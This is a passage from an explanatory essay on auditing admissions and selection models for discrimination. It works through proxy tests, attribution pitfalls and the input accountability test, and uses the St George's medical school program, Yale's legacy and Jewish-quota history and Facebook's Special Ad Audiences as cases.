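Guessing N for everyone gives a balanced error of 0.50, the same as tossing a coin. Guessing N for legacies and J for everyone else gets 75 per cent of N applicants and 5 per cent of J applicants wrong, which gives a balanced error of 0.40.

Feldman and colleagues connect this error to the four-fifths rule by treating the selection itself as a guess about group. Suppose an auditor guesses N for everyone the college admits and J for everyone it rejects. If the selection rates are *s*<sub>J</sub> and *s*<sub>N</sub>, the balanced error is (1 + *s*<sub>J</sub> − *s*<sub>N</sub>)/2. When the impact ratio is 0.8 or lower, *s*<sub>N</sub> is at least 1.25 times *s*<sub>J</sub>, and so

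BER ≤ ½ − *s*<sub>J</sub>/8

Any selection that fails the four-fifths rule therefore predicts group at least this well. If the best possible predictor has an error above the threshold, no model that uses these inputs and selects J applicants at rate *s*<sub>J</sub> can fail the rule. In the invented pool *s*<sub>J</sub> is 0.325, which gives a threshold of 0.459. Legacy status, which passed a correlation cut-off, has an error of 0.40. This is below the threshold, so the auditor cannot clear the file.

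For this test, the auditor needs group labels and the inputs, but not the model. That is useful when a company keeps its model secret, but the result shows what some model could do with the file, not what the company's model does. Yale's forms, for example, asked about applicants' parents. Suppose the parents' names and birthplaces would let an auditor recognise 80 per cent of Jewish applicants while mistaking 5 per cent of the others for Jews. The balanced error would be 0.125, and the test would flag the file even if the college used parents' names only to address its letters.

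The test is least useful for very selective institutions. If a college admits 1 of 200 J applicants and 16 of 800 N applicants, the impact ratio is 0.25, but the balanced error of its decisions is 0.4925. With a thousand applicants, an auditor could not reliably distinguish a predictor with that error from a coin toss. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a selection can have a balanced error arbitrarily close to 0.5 and still have a severe disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues warn that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from a group and hiring very few of them.

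An auditor who uses a weak predictor can also miss information about the trait that a better one would find. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) removed traits such as age and income from survey and census data, then compressed the remaining data into a few coordinates using several methods, none of them trained to predict anything. With a self-organising map, which places similar records near each other on a grid, one coordinate had a correlation of up to 0.85 with a removed trait. Five standard methods reached at most 0.44 on the same data, so an auditor who relied on them would have badly underestimated how much information about the trait was left.

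In many ordinary datasets, a good predictor can infer the protected trait from the other inputs. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well this works in datasets that researchers often use to study fairness. The AUC ranged from 0.68 for race in employment records to 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays. Chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex, but a hospital can hardly stop using them, so it has to find out whether its model uses that information.

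### Looking inside the model

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes how to look for a calculation inside the model that is associated with the trait and influences the decision. Its example is a bank that lends to people in mostly white ZIP codes. To hide this, the bank also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline, until its offer rates no longer differ by race. Comparing those rates would reveal no disparity, but the model's code still contains a step that sorts people by white and Black ZIP codes.

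They measure the association between a component *P* and the trait *Z* in both directions, so that a high score requires each to predict the other:

*d*(*P*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*P* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *P*)] / *H*(*P*, *Z*)

The measure of association equals 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if the possible proxy and the trait are independent. Influence is the probability that a person's decision changes when the model replaces their value of *P* with that of someone chosen at random. The algorithm calculates both numbers for every sub-expression in the code and reports those that reach both cut-offs. It requires the code, a sample of applicants with group labels, and an owner who does not try to evade the test.

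Suppose the invented college uses a test score that is unrelated to group or legacy status, and admits the top 80 per cent of legacies and the top 30 per cent of everyone else. Giving an applicant a random person's legacy status changes it with probability 2 × 0.21 × 0.79, or 0.33. The change affects the decision only for the half of applicants whose scores fall between the two cut-offs, so the influence of legacy status is 0.17, or about one decision in six. But its association with group is only 0.025. The proxy test flags an input only if it meets separate thresholds for association and influence, so any association threshold above 0.025 would let the legacy preference through, however large its influence.

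Multiplying association by influence works better here if the auditor measures both in percentage points. N applicants are 20 points more likely than J applicants to be legacies, and being a legacy raises the chance of admission by 50 points. The product, 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, is the whole gap between the selection rates of 42.5 and 32.5 per cent. In any model that adds up its weighted inputs, an auditor can multiply each input's weight by the difference between the groups' averages for that input, and the products add up to the gap in average scores. The gap is harder to divide among the inputs when the effect of one depends on another.

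Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, developed a faster version of the test for such additive models. If the model's score is *Ŷ* = β₁*X*₁ + … + βₙ*X*ₙ, a component can contain all, none or any fraction of each term:

*P* = α₁β₁*X*₁ + … + αₙβₙ*X*ₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

Association is the squared correlation between *P* and the trait, and influence is Var(*P*)/Var(*Ŷ*). Influence can exceed 1 when inputs partly cancel each other. For example, a model might subtract many points from J applicants' scores through one input and add most of those points back through another.

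Allowing fractions of terms helps to find proxies that no single input reveals. In one illustration, the first input has enough influence but too little association with the trait, and the second has the reverse problem. Seven-tenths of the first term plus all of the second passes the cut-offs for both influence and association. The algorithm searches for the most influential component above a given level of association. Its faster, approximate version can report proxies that are not there, but it does not miss real ones.

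Yeom and colleagues also let an auditor exempt an input whose use is justified and search for proxies in what remains. In one of the two law enforcement datasets they tested, exempting an input made the strongest proxy much weaker, which suggests that the model relied on race mainly through that input.

Yale had no code to examine, but an auditor could have fitted a statistical model to the readers' grades, using the school marks, test scores and personal ratings in the committee's volumes, and then tested that model. The model might have reproduced the readers' decisions on a different basis, and it would have left out anything the readers noticed but did not write down.

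### Why attribution scores can mislead

Many companies explain a model's decisions with attribution scores, which divide each prediction among the inputs. When inputs are correlated, an auditor who ignores a suspicious input because its score is small can make a mistake.

Suppose a college's file records whether an applicant's father is an alumnus and also gives the father's class year, as Yale's volumes did, with the year left blank if he did not attend. One model adds 50 points to an applicant's score for an alumni father, a second adds 50 if the class year is filled in, and a third adds 25 for each. All three make the same decisions, but an auditor who examines only inputs worth more than 30 points will flag the alumni field in the first model, the class year in the second, and nothing in the third. With ten overlapping inputs, a model could produce the same effect by giving each only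 5 points.

Some attribution methods change one input and hold the rest fixed. Here that would create an applicant who has an alumni father but no class on record. No such applicant exists, so the training data don't constrain how the model scores that case, and the score may reflect an accident of training. The influence measure of Datta and colleagues has the same problem, because it also assigns people values that may not fit the rest of their file.

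Sonna and Grastien prove a related result about protected traits. In their German credit records, every applicant for a car loan who is single is a man. Whenever the data contain a rule like this, two models can make the same decision about every real person even though only one of them would change a decision if the applicant's sex changed. An auditor who changed only the applicant's sex would call one model biased and clear the other. It is safer to group related inputs and measure their effect together, as Yeom and colleagues do with their components.

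### The input accountability test

An input can differ between groups partly for a good reason, but none of these tests separates that part of the difference from the rest. At most, they let an auditor exempt the whole input. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose an input accountability test that does separate them, in *Algorithmic Accountability* and its later version, *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (2020). The auditor removes the part of an input that reflects the quality the organisation legitimately wants, then checks whether what remains is still related to the trait.

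In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered a prison system's minimum height and weight for guards, which excluded many women. The prison system argued that guards needed to be strong. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement, but it did not accept height and weight as an adequate measure of strength, which the prison system could have tested directly.

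Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the problem with six men and six women who apply to be guards. All six men meet a height requirement and all six women fail it. Two of the women are strong enough for the job, and two of the men are not. Height predicts strength in this group, but every mistake favours a man or harms a woman. They also imagine a test of muscle mass that wrongly rejects one strong man and one strong woman, and wrongly accepts one weak man and one weak woman. More men than women pass this test too, but its errors do not favour either sex.

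To run the test on real data, the auditor first fits a regression that predicts the input from the legitimate target:

Height = α × Strength + ε

The residual ε is the part of each person's height that strength does not explain. The auditor then checks whether ε is correlated with sex. If it is, Bartlett and colleagues would exclude height from the model, even if that made the model somewhat less accurate. They reject correcting for sex inside the model instead, because scoring men and women differently would be disparate treatment.

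Yale's legacy preference would probably fail this test if the target were academic performance. Yale's president said that alumni sons got only slightly higher grades, so grades could explain almost none of the variation in who had an alumni father. In the invented pool, if legacy status is unrelated to grades, its correlation with group is still 0.20 after the regression. With 1,000 applicants, that is about six standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The input accountability test flags legacy status because grades do not account for this correlation, even though the correlation is weak enough to pass a cut-off.

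That sensitivity is a problem in large datasets. With 10,000 applicants, a leftover correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so almost any input might fail. Bartlett and colleagues discuss stricter significance levels for larger samples, but the auditor still has to decide how large a correlation matters. The basic test also assumes straight-line relationships and examines one input at a time.

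More seriously, the test depends on a sound measure of the target. If the prison had measured strength in a way that underrated women, that error would count as legitimate content, and a biased input could pass the test. An auditor could not have tested Yale's personal rating at all without a later measure of character.

Bartlett and colleagues also applied the test to lending and concluded that firms could use the results. The test is easier to apply to lenders than to colleges because lenders eventually learn which borrowers repaid.

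### When almost every input correlates with something

A common objection to all these methods is that almost every useful input correlates with some protected trait. School marks, income, vocabulary and length of employment all differ between groups, and a lender that removed every correlated input would have few useful ones left.

Datta and colleagues accept that, with enough inputs, an auditor can expect to predict any trait, so they require association in both directions. A full ZIP code may predict race, but a model might use it only to identify suburbs whose racial makeup is the same as anywhere else's. Knowing someone's race would not help predict whether they lived in one of those suburbs, so the component the model uses is not a proxy, even though the full ZIP code could be.

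Requiring association in both directions protects many ordinary inputs from being counted as proxies, but it also protects the legacy preference. In the invented pool, having an alumni parent is strong evidence that an applicant belongs to N, but three-quarters of N applicants have no alumni parent, so belonging to N is poor evidence of having one. This is part of the reason the preference scores only 0.025. An auditor who wants to catch rules that reward a minority of the favoured group should not require association in both directions.

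Removing an input's legitimate content is a better approach when the organisation has a measurable goal. School marks can differ between groups and still pass the input accountability test if the difference reflects later performance. Without such a measure, someone has to judge whether the input is acceptable. Datta and colleagues include this judgment in their definition: a component that passes both cut-offs counts as proxy discrimination only if a human reviewer finds its use inappropriate. They mention hairstyle, which American law did not treat as a proxy for race even when the two were highly correlated.

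Sharma suggests that reviewers base their threshold on inputs they already allow, such as credit scores. This makes decisions more consistent, but it also carries earlier judgements forward without checking them. For example, Yale's reviewers would have accepted whether an applicant's father was an alumnus as an input.

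## Checking what the model was trained to predict

Bartlett and colleagues' test and a model's training target both work only if somebody has fairly measured the quality that an organisation wants. In the 1980s, a London medical school used a program that matched its target very closely and still discriminated.

### The program at St George's

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School received about 2,500 applications a year, and its assessors rejected three-quarters of them without an interview. Around 70 per cent of those they interviewed got an offer, so most of the selection happened on paper. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, thought a computer could do this work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote a program to mimic them. He also hoped it would be more consistent than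 they were.

Franglen adjusted the program until, by 1979, its match with the selection panel's gradings reached 90 to 95 per cent. By 1982 it did all the initial screening. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* of March 1988, calls the match a correlation, while IEEE Spectrum describes it as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed. Either measure shows how closely the program copied the panel, but not whether the panel chose well.

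The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth and gave the program the result. The Commission for Racial Equality, which investigated the school under Britain's Race Relations Act, found that a non-European name could cost an applicant 15 points and that women lost 3 points on average, according to IEEE Spectrum. The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year because of their race or sex. If it interviewed a quarter of the 2,000, those 60 people would have filled 12 per cent of the interview places.

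The editorial stresses that the program added no bias and only reflected the panel's. Franglen's accuracy test could not have revealed that bias. Suppose the panel turned away 60 applicants a year because of race or sex and interviewed 60 others in their place. A program that had no penalties for race or sex, but otherwise copied the panel exactly, would disagree with it about 120 of the 2,000 applicants and agree about the other 94 per cent, which is as good a match as the school accepted. But a developer who keeps adjusting a program to match the panel more closely will tend to put the penalties in, because every discriminatory rejection the program fails to copy counts as an error.

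Deleting the race field would have removed one rule, but a modern model trained on the same gradings could relearn the penalty from surnames and birthplaces.

### How two lecturers exposed it

William Evans, a junior administrator, warned in 1984 that the program discriminated. His line manager told him to keep the matter confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who had worked on discrimination for years, tells the story in a blog post, *A Racist Episode*. By November 1986 Collier had written four letters to the dean about how the school chose its students, asking, among other things, what a handwritten number on each application form meant. He got one reply, which did not answer him, and the dean told him in a corridor that he would not understand the program.

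That month Collier walked past an open door and saw Evans entering applications on a screen with questions about sex and ethnicity. He asked Evans to enter an applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. He then asked Evans to change the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, so the school would have interviewed the first version and rejected the second. The 18-point difference equals the commission's 15 for a non-European name plus its 3 for women, although the program must have added these points rather than deducted them.

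Changing a single field can mislead an auditor when the inputs are correlated, as it could with the German credit records. Here the program had separate fields for the protected traits, and the score changed when Evans altered only those fields. Franglen came into the room and told Collier, "It used to be worse". The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the commission.

IEEE Spectrum adds that an internal review had already noticed rules that gave weight to names and birthplaces. Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Because the rules did come from past admissions, they repeated the panel's prejudice. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, and the school offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

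An audit that only counted students would have found no discrimination at St George's. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, and *A Blot on the Profession* says that St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. Burke and Collier had recently published an article accusing several of the other schools of discrimination.

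Those percentages mean little without the share of applicants who had non-European names. If that share was 20 per cent at St George's and 5 per cent at Westminster, and everyone who got a place took it, Westminster would have selected both groups at the same rate, while St George's would have had an impact ratio of 0.55. Nobody could calculate the real ratios because the national form did not ask about race. The commission recommended adding the question. Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* uses the case to argue that a high proportion of Black and Asian students in British universities does not prove that admissions are fair.

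### Comparing scores with later results

An auditor should start by writing down exactly what the model predicts, which may differ from what the organisation says it measures, such as "suitability". The program at St George's predicted the grade that a panel would have given an applicant. It was not trained to predict whether the applicant would pass the medical exams or become a good doctor.

Next, the auditor should find out who decided the outcome and what they knew about the applicant. The panel at St George's knew every applicant's name and birthplace. A mark given to an exam script identified only by number is a safer target, because the marker has fewer clues to the candidate's identity. Outcomes from later in life may also reflect discrimination. The same editorial cites a study of doctors who gained a higher qualification in psychiatry in 1981 or 1982. By 1984, four times as many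 overseas graduates as British ones were still in registrar posts, a training grade. If the editorial is right that this reflects discrimination, a model trained to predict promotion would learn to mark down overseas graduates.

The auditor can then compare the model's scores with a sounder outcome, separately for each group. To see how this could reveal a penalty, suppose that a higher score is better and that a school subtracts 15 points from everyone in group J. If *M* is the score an applicant's qualifications deserve and *Z* is 1 for members of J, the recorded score is

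*S* = *M* − 15*Z*

A J student with a recorded score of 60 has qualifications worth 75, while anyone else with a 60 has qualifications worth 60. If each point of *M* raises later exam marks by *k* on average, the J student should do better by 15*k*, or 6 marks if *k* is 0.4. Without a penalty, students with equal scores should get equal marks, whatever their group.

St George's had about 150 places a year, and 12 per cent of 150 is 18 students. If the marks of students with the same score have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the difference in average marks between the 18 and the other 132 is 2.5. An auditor could detect a gap of 6 marks from one year of results, but would need about four years to detect a gap of 3 marks with the same confidence.

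The comparison can also understate a penalty. Scores partly reflect luck, and people who score above their group's average have usually been luckier than those who score below it. If J applicants are less well prepared on average, their later exam results will tend to drop more than those of other applicants with the same score, which hides part of the gap. An auditor who used the panel's own grades as the outcome would see no gap, because the program reproduced the panel's treatment of both groups.

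### Applicants without an outcome

A college can see only how the students it admitted performed, not how rejected applicants would have done. Judging a criterion by admitted students alone can make a useless criterion look harmful or a useful one look useless. Suppose 400 people apply to a college that admits anyone with a strong academic record or a high personal rating, and that grades there depend only on the academic record.

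| Academic record | Personal rating | Applicants | Admitted | Average grade if admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Strong | Low | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Weak | High | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Weak | Low | 100 | 0 | 70 |

Among all 400 applicants, the personal rating is unrelated to grades, since those with a high rating and those with a low one would both average 75. Among the students on campus, however, those with a high rating average 75 and those with a low one average 80, because the college admitted some people on that rating despite their weak records. A model trained only on the students' grades would therefore learn to penalise a high personal rating.

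This distortion is smallest when the college selects only on a score it has recorded. Everyone with the same score then gets the same decision, so it is still fair to compare students with equal scores above the cut-off. St George's also interviewed applicants. If the interviewers expected more of applicants with non-European names, those admitted would be unusually good, and their later results would show a penalty that came from the interviewers, not the program.

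One remedy is to admit a few borderline applicants at random. If Ernest Thompson was right that Yale could pick its middle group by throwing cards down the stairs, a small lottery would have done the college little harm. It would also have shown how boys with low personal ratings did at Yale.

Sometimes an institution relaxes its limits for other reasons. According to Kinkead, Yale took 1,450 freshmen in 1946, 450 more than usual, and an auditor could have looked at how the additional students performed. But returning veterans filled much of that class, so the results might not have applied to 18-year-old boys in an ordinary year. An auditor can also follow rejected applicants to wherever they went instead, if the records exist.

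### How the sons of alumni did at Yale

A model trained on Yale's admission decisions would have learned something close to the limit on Jewish students if it had clues to who was Jewish, such as parents' names. The match would have been inexact because Yale's officials changed their standards to keep the Jewish share near a tenth, while the model would have applied the average penalty from its training data every year, however many Jewish boys applied.

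Yale had a better target available, because it knew its students' grades and used them to check its academic forecasts. It could have checked its preference for alumni sons the same way. In 1925 President Angell reported that alumni sons led in average grades by two-tenths of one per cent, a figure The Harvard Crimson ridiculed. A lead that small could easily be chance. If 15 per cent of a class of 850 were alumni sons, and grades had a standard deviation of 6 marks out of 100 (the size of the errors in Yale's later forecasts), the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 marks, three times the lead Angell reported.

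Selection should distort the 1925 figure less than later ones, because Yale was still accepting most applicants and the legacy preference was too new to have helped many of the students whose grades Angell was describing. Because the gap was so small, a model trained to predict grades would probably have given alumni sons little advantage, especially over Jewish students, who had higher average grades in that decade.

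By the 1950s the favoured groups were doing worse than their classmates. Kabaservice reports that private school graduates made up more than 60 per cent of the class of 1957, but less than half of its members of Phi Beta Kappa, the academic honour society, and only a sixth of its members of the engineering honour society. The five schools that sent the most boys to Yale, among them Andover and Exeter, accounted for about 200 students, a fifth of the class, but only five of the 64 members of Phi Beta Kappa, one from each school. About 2.5 per cent of the boys from those schools were members, compared with about 7.4 per cent of everyone else. If membership had been unrelated to school, the five schools would have had about 13 members, and a shortfall that large would seldom occur by chance.

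The evidence on alumni sons is vaguer. Kabaservice writes that in the early 1960s a disproportionate number failed or went on probation, but he gives no figures. Kinkead had heard the same about Princeton, and when she asked Waldo Johnston, who handled alumni relations, he said that things were not too different at Yale. He added that a sizeable number of alumni sons were in the top quarter of each class, but he did not say how many. They made up about a fifth of the students, so they would have needed about 50 of the 250 places in that quarter to match everyone else.

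A lower admissions standard for alumni sons and boarding-school boys would produce these results. Yale took nearly all of those who met its minimum and made the other applicants compete for the remaining places. The public school boys who got in would therefore have been stronger on average even if the two groups of applicants had been equally able. The honours lists are good evidence that Yale favoured certain schools, but weak evidence of the overall quality of those schools' applicants. They also cannot show how Yale treated Jewish applicants, because nobody broke the results down by religion.

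### Grades and future leaders

Yale's officials did not think grades were the right target. Arthur Howe, the dean of admissions, told Kinkead that choosing on academic ability alone would eliminate "quite a few future Presidents and great college teachers". He wondered what to do about a millionaire's son who was a mediocre student and rather supercilious but would one day inherit the means to do great good. Some alumni argued that the country's leaders would keep coming from old Yale families, with B and C averages and good records as citizens.

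Kingman Brewster, who became Yale's president in 1963, also wanted to educate leaders. But he expected knowledge and ability to matter more than background in the future, and he thought Yale might lose its share of leaders if it kept to past ideas of success. He and the alumni were making different predictions about who would become leaders, so evidence could have helped settle the argument.

To test Yale's claim, an auditor would have needed to define leadership before looking at the results, then follow admitted and rejected applicants for twenty or thirty years. The useful comparison is between men with the same academic forecast who differed in their personal ratings or in whether their fathers had gone to Yale. If the ratings measured leadership, the men with better ratings should have achieved more. The auditor would then repeat the comparison for Jewish applicants. Lower numbers were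 better on Yale's scale, so if Jewish applicants rated 5 did as well as other men rated 3, the readers had underrated them.

The auditor would also need to separate a man's own promise from the help he got from Yale. A graduate who became a banker might already have had the ability at eighteen, or his Yale degree might have got him the job. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders*, could address this problem for recent students because they linked admissions records from several selective colleges to tax returns and test scores. They concentrated on the "Ivy-Plus" colleges, the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford.

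Chetty and colleagues first estimated how attending an Ivy-Plus college affects students by comparing applicants admitted from a college's waiting list with those who weren't. Other Ivy-Plus colleges were no more likely to admit the first group than the second, which suggests that luck largely determined who got in from the waiting list. In the 2023 working paper, attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of a leading public one raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners by about 60 per cent. The version published in 2026 lowers this estimate to 50 per cent.

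They then estimated how each applicant would have done at an average Ivy-Plus college:

estimated outcome = actual outcome + (effect of an average Ivy-Plus college − effect of the college attended)

Once applicants could be compared on equal terms, the researchers could test which parts of an application were associated with later success. The table gives the working paper's results in percentage points. The baseline is the rate for applicants who were neither legacies nor recruited athletes and had low academic and non-academic ratings.

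| Outcome | Baseline | High academic rating | High non-academic rating | Legacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the top 1 per cent of earners (predicted from employer at 25) | 11.4% | +3.6 | No significant difference | −1.1 |
| Attending an elite graduate school | 8.4% | +6.7 | No association | No association |
| Working at a prestigious firm | 22.4% | +7.3 | No association | No association |

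The published version reaches the same general conclusion, that academic credentials predict later success well, while legacy status and non-academic credentials are either unrelated to success or associated with slightly less of it.

Chetty and colleagues found that alumni children had an advantage only at the college their parents had attended, and were no more likely than similar applicants to get into the other Ivy-Plus colleges. This suggests that the advantage doesn't reflect strengths the ratings miss, since other colleges should want those too. The non-academic ratings also depended heavily on an applicant's school. Among applicants with the same test scores, those from private schools with high admission rates had much better non-academic ratings than those from public schools, though their academic ratings were no higher.

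This is strong evidence that these preferences do not pick out future high earners, but they could be defended on other grounds. The analysis covers only people whom a college admitted or put on its waiting list, and it assumes that a college helps all kinds of students equally. Earnings and employers are poor measures of kindness or public service, and the researchers note that colleges may have aims that the study's outcomes do not capture. Results for recent students also cannot show that Yale's personal ratings predicted nothing in 1955.

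Even a full record of the careers of Yale's applicants in this period might have been misleading. In *Old Boys' Clubs and Upward Mobility Among the Educational Elite*, Michelman, Price and Zimmerman (2021) studied Harvard in the 1920s and 1930s, where exclusive clubs dominated social life. Boys from prestigious private schools were over-represented in the clubs, which had almost no high academic achievers or members of ethnic minorities. Club members later earned 32 per cent more than other students. In an earlier draft, Michelman and colleagues reported that the private school boys did better socially than their classmates but worse academically.

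Harvard assigned rooms partly at random, so the researchers could measure how well-connected neighbours affected a student. Living near them led to more club memberships and more careers in finance for boys from private schools, but had no effect or a negative one for the others. If Yale's social life worked in a similar way, its personal ratings could have predicted success simply because the admissions readers liked the same boys as the clubs did. A model trained to predict leadership, with those careers as the measure of it, would have learned to choose the same boys.

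## Removing an input and running the selection again

An auditor who suspects that a rule widens the gap between groups can remove the rule, repeat the selection and compare the two admitted classes. Machine-learning researchers call this ablation. Unlike a correlation, it shows how many people from each group would have got in without the rule.

The invented college admits 80 per cent of legacies and 30 per cent of everyone else, filling its 405 places with 340 N and 65 J applicants. If it drops the preference, and legacies are otherwise no stronger or weaker than other applicants, every applicant has a 40.5 per cent chance of admission. The college then admits 324 N and 81 J applicants, so J gains 16 places and the impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 1.

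The auditor has to keep the number of places fixed. If the college admitted 30 per cent of all applicants, it would fill only 300 places. J would get 60 of them, five fewer than before, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the preference had helped J.

Removing one rule at a time can also miss an effect that two rules share. Suppose 150 of the 200 N legacies, and no other applicants, attended boarding schools that the college also favours, and that either advantage alone gives an applicant an 80 per cent chance of admission.

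| Preferences in force | J applicants admitted, out of 405 |
|---|---|
| Legacy and boarding school | 65 |
| Legacy only | 65 |
| Boarding school only | 67 |
| Neither | 81 |

An auditor who removed one preference at a time would find that neither mattered much, because most of the favoured applicants would still have the other. The two preferences together left J with 16 fewer places.

### Yale in 1962 and 1966

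Yale twice changed its admissions in ways that resemble an ablation. Karabel told Tablet that the college ended its unofficial Jewish quota in 1962, and that the Jewish share of the entering class rose from 11 to 16 per cent. In 1966 Yale reduced the advantages of alumni sons and private school applicants, and the Jewish share rose from 16 to 30 per cent in one year.

Those percentages come from an interview, and other evidence supports some better than others. The 11 per cent fits the share of about a tenth that Oren and Kabaservice give for the 1950s. Kabaservice also writes that the number of Jewish students increased dramatically under R. Inslee Clark, who became dean of admissions in 1965 and chose the class that entered in 1966. But Clark recalled that "no one counted Jews" when his office picked that class, so the 30 per cent must come from some other count or estimate. The date of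 the first change is also uncertain. If the limit ended in about 1960, as Oren says, the share took two years to change.

In 1961 Yale accepted 53 per cent of the alumni sons who applied, and alumni sons made up 24 per cent of the class. In Clark's first two years it accepted 37 and then 38 per cent, and their share of the class fell to 14.5 and then 12 per cent. Even these lower acceptance rates were well above the rate for all applicants, so Yale had weakened the preference but not abolished it. The 53 per cent figure is less certain, because Kabaservice also writes that Yale was admitting more than two-thirds of alumni sons in the early 1960s.

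The legacy change alone cannot explain a 14-point rise in the Jewish share of the class. Suppose that alumni sons still made up 24 per cent of the class in 1965 and that none of them was Jewish. Jewish students, who were 16 per cent of the class, would then have been 21 per cent of the students without an alumni father. The fall in the share of alumni sons to 14.5 per cent freed 9.5 places in every hundred. If Jewish applicants had taken 21 per cent of those places, their share would have risen by 2 points, to 18 per cent. Even if they had taken all of them, it would have reached only 25.5 per cent.

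For the overall Jewish share to reach 30 per cent, the share among students without an alumni father had to rise from 21 to 35 per cent. Most of the increase therefore came from a change in which of these students applied, got in or chose to enrol.

Clark had changed almost everything that could affect the outcome. He replaced nearly the whole admissions staff, doubled its size and hired more people who had gone to public schools or had no connection with Yale. Within a year his staff were visiting more than a thousand schools, twice as many as before. He abandoned the geographical criteria, which had favoured midwestern states with long Yale traditions, and recruited more heavily in eastern cities, especially around New York. He also scrapped the rankings that had practically guaranteed places to boys from favoured schools.

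In 1966 Yale stopped considering whether an applicant could afford the fees, and its spending on grants rose by almost half. Academic standards also rose. The new class's average verbal test score would have ranked in the top tenth of the class that entered nine years earlier. Any of these changes could have helped Jewish applicants, particularly boys with high marks at public schools in New York.

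Some of the 14 points may also be a delayed effect of ending the quota, because a school that had given up on Yale would not have begun sending applicants as soon as the quota ended. When Clark visited Abraham Lincoln High School in Brooklyn, its principal, Abe Lass, told him not to expect the school's top Jewish student, who would go to City College or Columbia. Clark asked whether he would get some candidates if he came back the next year, and Lass said that he might, but that it could take a while.

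The order of the two changes could also mislead an auditor. If Yale had dropped the legacy preference in 1955, when officials were still holding the Jewish share near a tenth, they could have given the freed places to other non-Jewish boys. The auditor would then have seen no change in Jewish enrolment and concluded that the preference was harmless.

A comparison with Harvard would have strengthened the evidence from 1966. Harvard kept its school rankings when Yale and Princeton dropped theirs, so a similar rise in its Jewish share would suggest a cause common to both colleges. Admissions figures for comparison are available for one private school, Choate. In 1968 Harvard accepted 28 of 61 Choate applicants, Princeton 17 of 30, and Yale 5 of 28. Yale had become less willing than its rivals to admit Choate boys, though different boys may have applied to each college.

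For a cleaner test, an auditor could have taken the 1960 folders, covered the line giving the father's Yale class, and asked new readers to grade the applicants again. The closest evidence is Arthur Howe's guess in 1955 that 30 to 40 of that year's alumni sons might not have got in without the preference. If Jewish boys had taken a fifth of those places, they would have gained six to eight places, less than one per cent of the class.

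### Facebook's audiences without age or sex

Software makes a controlled comparison much easier, because an auditor can run the old and new versions side by side. A lawsuit made this possible for Facebook's Lookalike Audiences, a tool that took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who shared "common qualities" with them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in 2018, and in a settlement the next year the company agreed to offer a modified version for housing, credit and job advertisements. The new tool, Special Ad Audiences, did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code or the profile field "interested in".

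Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, drew lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, varying the proportion of men, and used each list to build one audience with each of the two tools. They then showed both audiences the same advertisement for Google's search engine and used Facebook's statistics to see who received it.

Removing the fields made little difference. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1 per cent of the people who saw the advertisement through the old tool and 91.2 per cent through the new one. For a list of men, the corresponding figures were over 99 and over 95 per cent. The results for age were also very similar. When the list contained people aged 18 to 24, the audience's average age was about 22 under either tool.

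Facebook did not break down an advertisement's viewers by race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's race. They measured what share of a large list of Black voters appeared in each audience, and did the same with a similar list of white voters.

| List given to the tool | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
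| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this test, when the list contained Black voters, the ratio between the two races was 3.8 to 1 with the old tool and 5.1 to 1 with the new one. But when the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists for each race, they found a slightly smaller skew with the new tool. Most people in the audiences were not in the voter records, so the figures cannot establish the racial make-up of a whole audience.

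An all-female list is a severe test, because whatever its members have in common is likely to be related to sex. The researchers also tried a list that an employer might use. They matched about 11,000 users to Facebook staff email addresses, asked for a Special Ad audience that resembled them, and advertised a job search. Men made up 88 per cent of the people who saw the ad, compared with 54 per cent for an audience based on random phone numbers.

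In a June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences and to build a system that compares the sex and estimated race of the people who see a housing advertisement with those of the people eligible to see it, and reduces the difference. The first settlement was meant to prevent discrimination by withholding information about the trait, but the second required Meta to estimate it.

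### An admissions model without race

In another ablation, removing the protected trait greatly changed the selection. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, studied 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university. They trained a model on three years of admission decisions and used it to rank the 15,540 applicants from the following year. The 20% of applicants with the highest predicted chance of admission formed the top pool, which admissions staff would read first.

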